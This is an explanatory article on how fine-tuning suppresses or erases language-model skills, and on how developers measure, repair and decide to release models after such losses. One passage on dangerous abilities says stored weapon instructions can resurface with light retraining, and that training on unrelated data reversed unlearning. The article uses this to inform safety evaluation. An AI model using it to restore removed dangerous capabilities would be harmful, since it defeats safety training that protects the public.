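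In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026; not the group behind *RL Forgets!*) tracked skills from when a model stopped using them to when it lost them. They trained small networks on sequences from an artificial grammar. Each sequence begins as one symbol, which a rule replaces with two others. Rules then replace each new symbol in the same way, giving 16 tokens after four levels. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable rules, much as one idea can be worded six ways. The fine-tuning data used only three of the six, so the model had to stop using the other three but had nothing new to learn.

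To measure generation, the researchers had the model write 8,192 sequences at each checkpoint, identified the rules it had used, and calculated what share of them were deleted rules. This share quickly fell from about half to nearly zero.

To measure representation, they took a sequence x that used only the kept rules and replaced one rule with a deleted synonym to get a new sequence, Rx. They then compared the model's activations just before the last token:

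q = average of (1/d) × h(x) · h(Rx)

Here h is the list of d activations, rescaled so that each list has the same average and spread, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If q is near 1, the model still treats the deleted rule as a synonym of the kept one. The researchers also replaced the symbol with a different one to find the value of q to expect when two expressions have different meanings.

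After the model stopped producing the deleted rules, q stayed close to 1 and began to fall towards the comparison value only after orders of magnitude more steps. Until then, the model could still use text containing deleted rules to predict what came next. But when the first half of a sequence contained deleted rules, the model wrote almost all of the second half with kept rules.

Suppression and erasure seem to have different causes. Training steadily moves the model away from the deleted rules, so the time to suppression is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The representations decay through random variation in the updates, which partly cancels out, so the time to erasure is inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Tripling the learning rate therefore makes suppression three times faster and erasure nine times faster, which shortens the period in which the skill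 is hidden but intact.

Slow relearning doesn't prove that a skill's representations have been erased. After the rules were suppressed but before they were erased, the model relearned rules at the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them. It relearned rules at the lowest level more slowly than a new network did, even though its representations were intact, because it first had to undo the suppression.

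### English and French

Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with 34 million parameters, which they pretrained on documents that switched randomly between English and French. When they continued training on English alone, the model stopped writing French long before step 100. To see whether it still represented French, they compared its activations for real French sentences with those for the same sentences in scrambled word order. The two sets of activations became much more alike only after about 100 steps, a sign that the model was losing the ability to tell real French from scrambled French.

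This gap was short. At the experiment's batch size, 100 steps amount to about 3.3 million tokens, or 0.1% of the pretraining data. A larger model might keep its French for longer, but the experiment gives no reason to assume that light fine-tuning always preserves a skill.

After 100 steps of training on English, the model recovered its French almost immediately when trained on both languages again. After 1,000 steps or more, recovery took nearly as long as it took a model trained only on English to learn French. That English-only model learned French faster than a new network did, because some of what it had learned applied to both languages. If the researchers had used only the new network as a baseline, they would have mistaken this general knowledge for remembered French.

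They call the separation between suppression and erasure a general phenomenon of fine-tuning, but their evidence for larger models is thin. In Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained to use one code format instead of several, the separation appeared only in some cases.

### Does the pattern hold for preference tuning?

These experiments all used supervised training on a narrower range of text. Preference tuning differs in ways that could speed up or slow erasure. DPO can directly train a model against a kind of answer, whereas the grammar experiment only left some rules out. Luo and colleagues' explanation of slow decay depends on training having no consistent effect on the representations of unused rules, which may not be true when those rules appear in rejected answers.

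They also found that pulling the parameters back towards their pretrained values could preserve the representations. The KL penalty in RLHF differs because it restrains the model's outputs on the training prompts, not its parameters.

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" that hides a model's underlying capabilities and rarely changes the capabilities themselves. A few steps of further training can bring the hidden capabilities back. This fits the early stage that Luo and colleagues observed, but not the later one, when the representations decay. To find out which happens in preference tuning, researchers could repeat the retraining and representation tests on a base model, its SFT version and several checkpoints from DPO.

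### Should evaluators test base models for hidden abilities?

People who assess AI systems for dangerous abilities disagree about whether testing the base model is a useful precaution. Supporters argue that preference tuning can train a model to stop showing an ability without removing it. For example, a chess program rewarded for keeping games close but punished for winning would have a low rating, even though it would need considerable skill to keep every game close and still lose. Testing the program before this training would give a better idea of its strength.

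Base models may also show abilities that nobody thought to test in a chat model. Users of GPT-4's base model reported that it could tell who wrote unsigned drafts. Chat models often avoid such guesses. Format may matter too. Most chess games in pretraining data are plain lists of moves, so a model may play better when continuing such a list than when discussing a game with a user.

Critics of testing base models argue that post-training makes models better at programming, mathematics and long tasks, because developers want these abilities. Base models tend to do badly on long, open-ended work even with good prompts, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-4's base model performed poorly in its tests of this kind. A low score from a base model could therefore be falsely reassuring. Critics prefer to test a version tuned to do every task as well as possible and never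 refuse, often called a "helpful-only" model. Some people who favour testing base models accept that this version would score higher, but worry that creating it would be dangerous.

Specifying the type of ability resolves much of this disagreement. For short questions, testing a base model with worked examples is informative. Bigoulaeva and colleagues instruction-tuned 90 models and found their performance significantly correlated with that of base models given examples. That result does not extend to tasks that take hundreds of actions, for which a helpful-only model is the better choice. When an ability matters for safety, it makes sense to test both models and treat the higher score as a lower limit on what the model can do.

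A base model's success shows only that the ability existed before fine-tuning. To learn whether the released model still has it, the evaluator has to test that model, if necessary with brief retraining.

### When the distinction matters

Anyone repairing a model needs to know whether the skill is available, stored or erased. An available skill may need only a better prompt, and a stored one may return after a little training. An erased skill has to be taught again, which could be expensive for something like a low-resource language.

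The distinction also matters when the missing ability is dangerous. If a model still stores instructions for making a weapon but has stopped giving them, anyone who can fine-tune it may be able to make it give them again. They may not need dangerous examples, since Doshi and Stickland found that training on unrelated data brought back almost all of the accuracy that unlearning had removed. Jain and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally undo a model's safety training in the same way. A safety assessment should therefore count a stored ability as present even if the model no longer shows it.

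The distinction matters little to someone who only uses the model as released. If a pharmacy's assistant gives wrong answers in Telugu, it doesn't help a customer that a probe can find the right answer in the model's activations or that an hour of retraining would restore it. An evaluator who wants to know how well the assistant serves such customers should report its default score.

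## Choosing a repair and deciding on release

Once an evaluator confirms that a model lost a skill, the developer must decide whether to retrain the model, repair it or release it anyway. A good first step is to find out when the loss happened.

### Finding the stage that caused the loss

Developers usually save a checkpoint, a copy of the model, after each training stage. Running the same slices on every checkpoint shows at which stage a score fell. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ACLArena* with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model, which they trained in turn on mathematics, answering questions with a search tool, handling requests from an online shop's customers, and following instructions.

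| Checkpoint | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Search (Natural Questions) | E-commerce (τ³-Bench retail) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| After mathematics | 25.8 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| After search | 23.3 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| After e-commerce | 6.0 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| After instructions | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

The search score fell from 45.2 to 14.6 in the e-commerce stage and recovered to 33.5 in the final stage. An evaluator who compared only the base model with the final model would see search improve by 20 points and miss the loss.

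The last stage included no search training, so the e-commerce stage can't have erased the whole skill. But some of the recovery may come from a general improvement in following instructions. A copy of the base model trained only on instructions scored 26.4 on the search test, twice the base model's score.

E-commerce training doesn't always harm search. Applied directly to the base model, it raised the search score from 13.3 to 19.3. In the sequence, it damaged what the search stage had added. The researchers trained one model in one order, so another order might produce different losses.

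The e-commerce stage consisted of SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and testing the checkpoint between the two would show which caused the loss. With 64 checkpoints inside a stage, an evaluator could test the middle one and keep halving the range, which takes only six tests. But this works only if a skill doesn't recover after it declines, so it is safer to test checkpoints at regular intervals.

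Outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes the checkpoints, as the Tulu 3 project did.

### Averaging the old and new weights

The cheapest repair needs no training. The developer averages each parameter of the old and new models:

θ = α × θ_old + (1 − α) × θ_new

With α = 0.2, every parameter moves a fifth of the way back to its old value. In 2023, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* reported that averaging the old and new parameters reduced the forgetting that RLHF had caused.

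Harmon and colleagues had less success in 2025, when they averaged each of three tuned 7-billion-parameter models with its starting model. For two of the three, even a small share of the old weights made performance worse. The third improved slightly overall but also lost some correct answers. They note that they merged only two checkpoints at a time, while earlier work often merged eight or more, and that their models may have drifted unusually far apart.

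The distance between the old and new models could explain the conflict. Averaging works only if the models between them are also good, which is more likely when the two are close. Wang and colleagues found that SFT typically changed the parameters three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning did. A model may therefore stay close enough to its starting point for averaging to work after RLHF but not after heavy SFT, though this is a guess.

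Thede and colleagues merged models tuned on legal data with the original assistants in various proportions. A larger share of the original reduced forgetting but also reduced the gain in legal skill, so merging may be little better than stopping training early. A developer can check this by finding an earlier checkpoint with the same legal score as the merged model and comparing how much the two have lost in other skills.

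Equal averaging also doesn't treat all skills equally. Let δ₁ to δ₄ be the changes that the four ACLArena stages made to the base model's parameters θ₀. The first checkpoint contains only δ₁, the second contains δ₁ and δ₂, and so on, so the average of all four checkpoints is

θ₀ + δ₁ + ¾δ₂ + ½δ₃ + ¼δ₄

Averaging the checkpoints this way keeps all the mathematics training but only half of the e-commerce training. When Wang and colleagues did this, the e-commerce score fell from 29.6 to 11.8.

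### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 addition is the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

A lower LoRA rank limits how much fine-tuning can change the model. In Thede and colleagues' experiments, models trained with higher ranks learned more law but forgot more of everything else. LoRA therefore offered the same trade-off as merging.

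Wang and colleagues avoided part of this trade-off by training a separate LoRA addition for each skill, so training a new skill can't overwrite an old one. The system picks an addition based on the instructions and tools it is given. They haven't tested this on a conversation that needs two skills at once, such as a customer request that also requires a web search.

### Replaying earlier skills

Replay mixes examples of old skills into the new training data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes combining replay with LoRA to teach Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, Welsh among other things. The original model had written the answers in 22% of the training examples. The tuned model scored 61.3% on a Welsh knowledge test, up from 56%, and its score on school mathematics barely changed, from 93.6% to 94.0%.

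This is encouraging, but there was no run without replay at that size, so replay may not be the cause. The original model officially supports six languages besides English, and the published evaluation covers none of them. Since some of the worst losses in CapTrack were in languages other than English, these six were an obvious thing to test.

Drayson's trials on a 4-billion-parameter model suggest that replay can restore one skill without restoring another. Without replay, tuning lowered the instruction-following score from 88.7% to 86.1% and the mathematics score from 85.8% to 81.7%. With replay, the instruction-following score was 88.2%, but the mathematics score was still low at 81.1%. This difference is expected because the replayed prompts were chats and instructions. The evidence is weak, though, because Drayson also changed other settings between runs, and the recovery in instruction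 following amounts to only about 11 of 541 prompts.

Replaying examples of a skill does not guarantee that the model will keep it. Wang and colleagues trained four expert models, one per skill, and tuned the final model on a mixture of their successful answers. Search and mathematics recovered, but the instruction-following score fell from 84.8 to 53.6, even though the mixture included instruction-following answers.

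They had more success with distillation, which uses the saved checkpoints as teachers. The final model generates answers, and the checkpoint from the relevant stage provides target probabilities for every token. The table compares these repairs, and its last column is the unweighted average of the four scores.

| Model | Mathematics | Search | E-commerce | Instructions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
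| Final model, no repair | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 | 39.5 |
| Averaged checkpoints | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 | 35.0 |
| Replay | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 | 44.7 |
| Separate LoRA additions | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 | 47.2 |

The separate additions did best overall, but they also received further reinforcement learning on each skill, which averaging did not.

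Distillation from only one teacher can damage other skills. Wang and colleagues had the search checkpoint teach the e-commerce checkpoint, and the search score rose from 14.6 to 48.4. They write that this largely preserved the e-commerce skill, but the retail score fell from 34.0 to 15.8. Four other scores listed for that model are identical to the replay model's, so the researchers may have copied some numbers into the wrong row.

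### Selecting preference data

A developer can also prevent some of the damage by choosing which preference pairs to train on. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) rate the risk of each pair before training. One sign of risk is a large gap between the two answers' average log probabilities per token under the original model. If the preferred answer's average is much higher, the model has little left to learn from the pair, and if the rejected answer's is much higher, training has to change the model a great deal.

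The researchers tested this with DPO on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons. They divided the pairs into fifths by risk and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each fifth. Training on the lowest-risk fifth lowered the model's average over five general tests by 0.08 points, and training on the highest-risk fifth lowered it by 3.48 points. A large difference in length between the two answers in a pair was also a warning sign. Pairs that shared much of their vocabulary with general test material did no extra harm, but the model learned less about people's preferences from them.

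Kim and colleagues then combined the three measures and trained on the 5% of pairs with the lowest risk. In the table, "loss" is the fall in the average over the five tests. "Gain" is the rise in the share of new pairs where the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Both are in percentage points.

| Model and preference data | All pairs: loss | Gain | Random 5%: loss | Gain | Selected 5%: loss | Gain |
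|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 | 3.76 | 2.09 | 3.16 | 0.86 | 4.61 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 | 3.33 | 1.13 | 1.92 | 0.38 | 3.39 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.93 | 10.82 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 | 8.06 | 0.70 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 8.37 |

Training on a random 5% of the pairs avoided between 51% and 80% of the skill loss, so most of the protection came from training less. Three passes over 5% of the helpfulness pairs take about 50 updates, compared with about 1,000 for the full set. Careful selection mattered more for the gain, keeping it at or above the level reached with all the pairs.

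The results are more mixed for individual skills. For Llama on helpfulness, the selected pairs beat the random ones by 1.2 points on average, but 1.1 of those points came from nine more correct solutions to HumanEval's 164 programming problems. The instruction-following score fell from 80.6% to 78.5% with the selected pairs, but only to 80.2% with the random ones.

### When the average recovers but the skill does not

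To judge a repair, an evaluator can calculate how much of each loss it reversed:

recovery = (score after repair − score after tuning) / (score before tuning − score after tuning)

Results from LESS, one of the older selection methods that Kim and colleagues tested, show why recovery needs to be measured for each skill. DPO on all the harmlessness pairs lowered Llama's average score from 76.9% to 71.4%. With pairs chosen by LESS, the average was 74.8%, which recovers 63% of the loss. But instruction following, which had fallen from 80.6% to 74.1% with all the pairs, was only 74.5% with the LESS pairs, which recovers 5% of the loss. Much of the improvement in the average came from programming, where the score ended above its original level.

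In ACLArena, distillation raised the model's mean score by 5.2 points, but its e-commerce score was 27.7, lower than the 29.6 it scored without distillation and its earlier peak of 34.0. The repair would not have helped anyone who needed the model to serve shop customers.

The recovery percentage is unreliable when the original loss was small. Distillation's recovery on e-commerce was −43%, but that figure reflects a 1.9-point fall that could easily be noise. It is better to show the scores alongside the percentage.

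### Setting weights and minimum levels

A developer can base the release decision on a weighted average, minimum levels for particular skills, or both. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to replace its assistant. It weights each skill by how often customers use it, multiplied by how harmful an error would be, then scales the weights to add up to 1.

| Skill | Share of questions | Harm per error | Weight | Current model | New model | Minimum |
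|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, in English | 60% | 3 | 0.78 | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Medicines, in Telugu | 5% | 3 | 0.07 | 88% | 70% | 85% |
| Opening hours and stock | 35% | 1 | 0.15 | 92% | 95% | 80% |

The weighted average rises from 90.2% to 92.6%, so the chain should release the new model under that rule, but not under the rule that sets a minimum for Telugu.

The case for release has some merit. In 10,000 questions, the new model would make 240 fewer errors about medicines in English and 90 more in Telugu. But errors for Telugu speakers would rise from 60 to 150, and these customers would gain nothing from the improvement in English. For a weighted average to count against release, the chain would have to treat an error in Telugu as about three times as harmful as the same error in English, which would be hard to justify. A minimum level is a more honest way to express the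 view that no group of customers should get dangerous advice so that others can get better advice. The chain could also use the new model in English and keep the old one for Telugu until a repair works.

Chance can raise a score above a minimum level, so a model should pass only if the lower end of its confidence interval is above the minimum. With 400 Telugu questions, the current model's 88% has a one-sided 95% lower limit of 85.3%, which barely passes. A long list of minimums also blocks good models, because every added test is another chance to fail through bad luck. It is better to set minimums for a few skills and test those thoroughly.

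A developer could instead limit how far each skill may fall, for example to a "minor" loss on Thede and colleagues' scale, which is up to 5%. This suits a skill with no obvious minimum, but small losses add up. Five releases that each lose 4.9% would together lose 22%. The developer can avoid this by comparing every release with both the previous one and the same early version. To claim that a skill is intact, the developer still needs a separate test with a margin fixed beforehand.

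The team that trained the model has an interest in releasing it, so it shouldn't set the levels alone. In this example, pharmacists can judge which errors are dangerous, and the chain can check its records to see how often customers ask each kind of question. Telugu-speaking customers, or someone who represents them, should have a say in the Telugu minimum because a low one would harm them. All of them should agree on the levels before seeing the new model's results. If the chain later makes an exception, it should record who approved it and why.

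### Keeping some slices hidden

Once a team has used a slice to choose or adjust a repair, the model's score on that slice is no longer a fair test of the result. The repair may also have damaged a skill that nobody was measuring.

Kim and colleagues set aside part of their general test data to choose their settings, but those questions came from the same five benchmarks as the final test. Their reported HumanEval scores also match a test on all 164 problems, so either they set aside no programming problems, or they used some both to choose settings and to judge the outcome. Either way, their results give little evidence about skills outside the five benchmarks, such as working in other languages.

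Tests on related tasks can reveal more damage than tests on the trained task. In ACLArena, replay lowered the retail score by 7 points, from 29.6 to 22.3. The score on telecoms customer service, which was not in the training data, fell by 24 points, from 45.9 to 21.7.

A developer can divide each slice into one part for finding losses, one for adjusting repairs and one for the final decision. Someone outside the repair team should keep the last part, along with a few whole skills that the team doesn't know will be tested. Each time a model fails and the team tries again, results on the final questions become less reliable, so the developer should replace those questions after a few attempts.

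### What to publish

Releases differ in how much others can check. Thede and colleagues published their test code and questions but not their tuned models or training data, so other people can apply the tests to new models but can't rerun the original comparisons. Drayson released the weights and the post-training data, so anyone can test whether Jupiter-N can still use French.

A report on skill losses should include:

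- the exact versions of the models compared, the training between them, and the scores of any checkpoints in between
- the rule that defines each slice, the number of questions in it, and the date on which the evaluator fixed it
- the full prompts, templates, sampling settings and scoring code
- each model's result on every question, with codes in place of any questions that must stay secret
- scores before and after tuning, lost and gained answers, and confidence intervals for each skill
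- the number of training runs, and how much the results varied between them
- every repair tried, including those that failed, and the slices used to adjust it
- the weights and minimum levels, who set them and when, and any exceptions
- the skills that nobody tested
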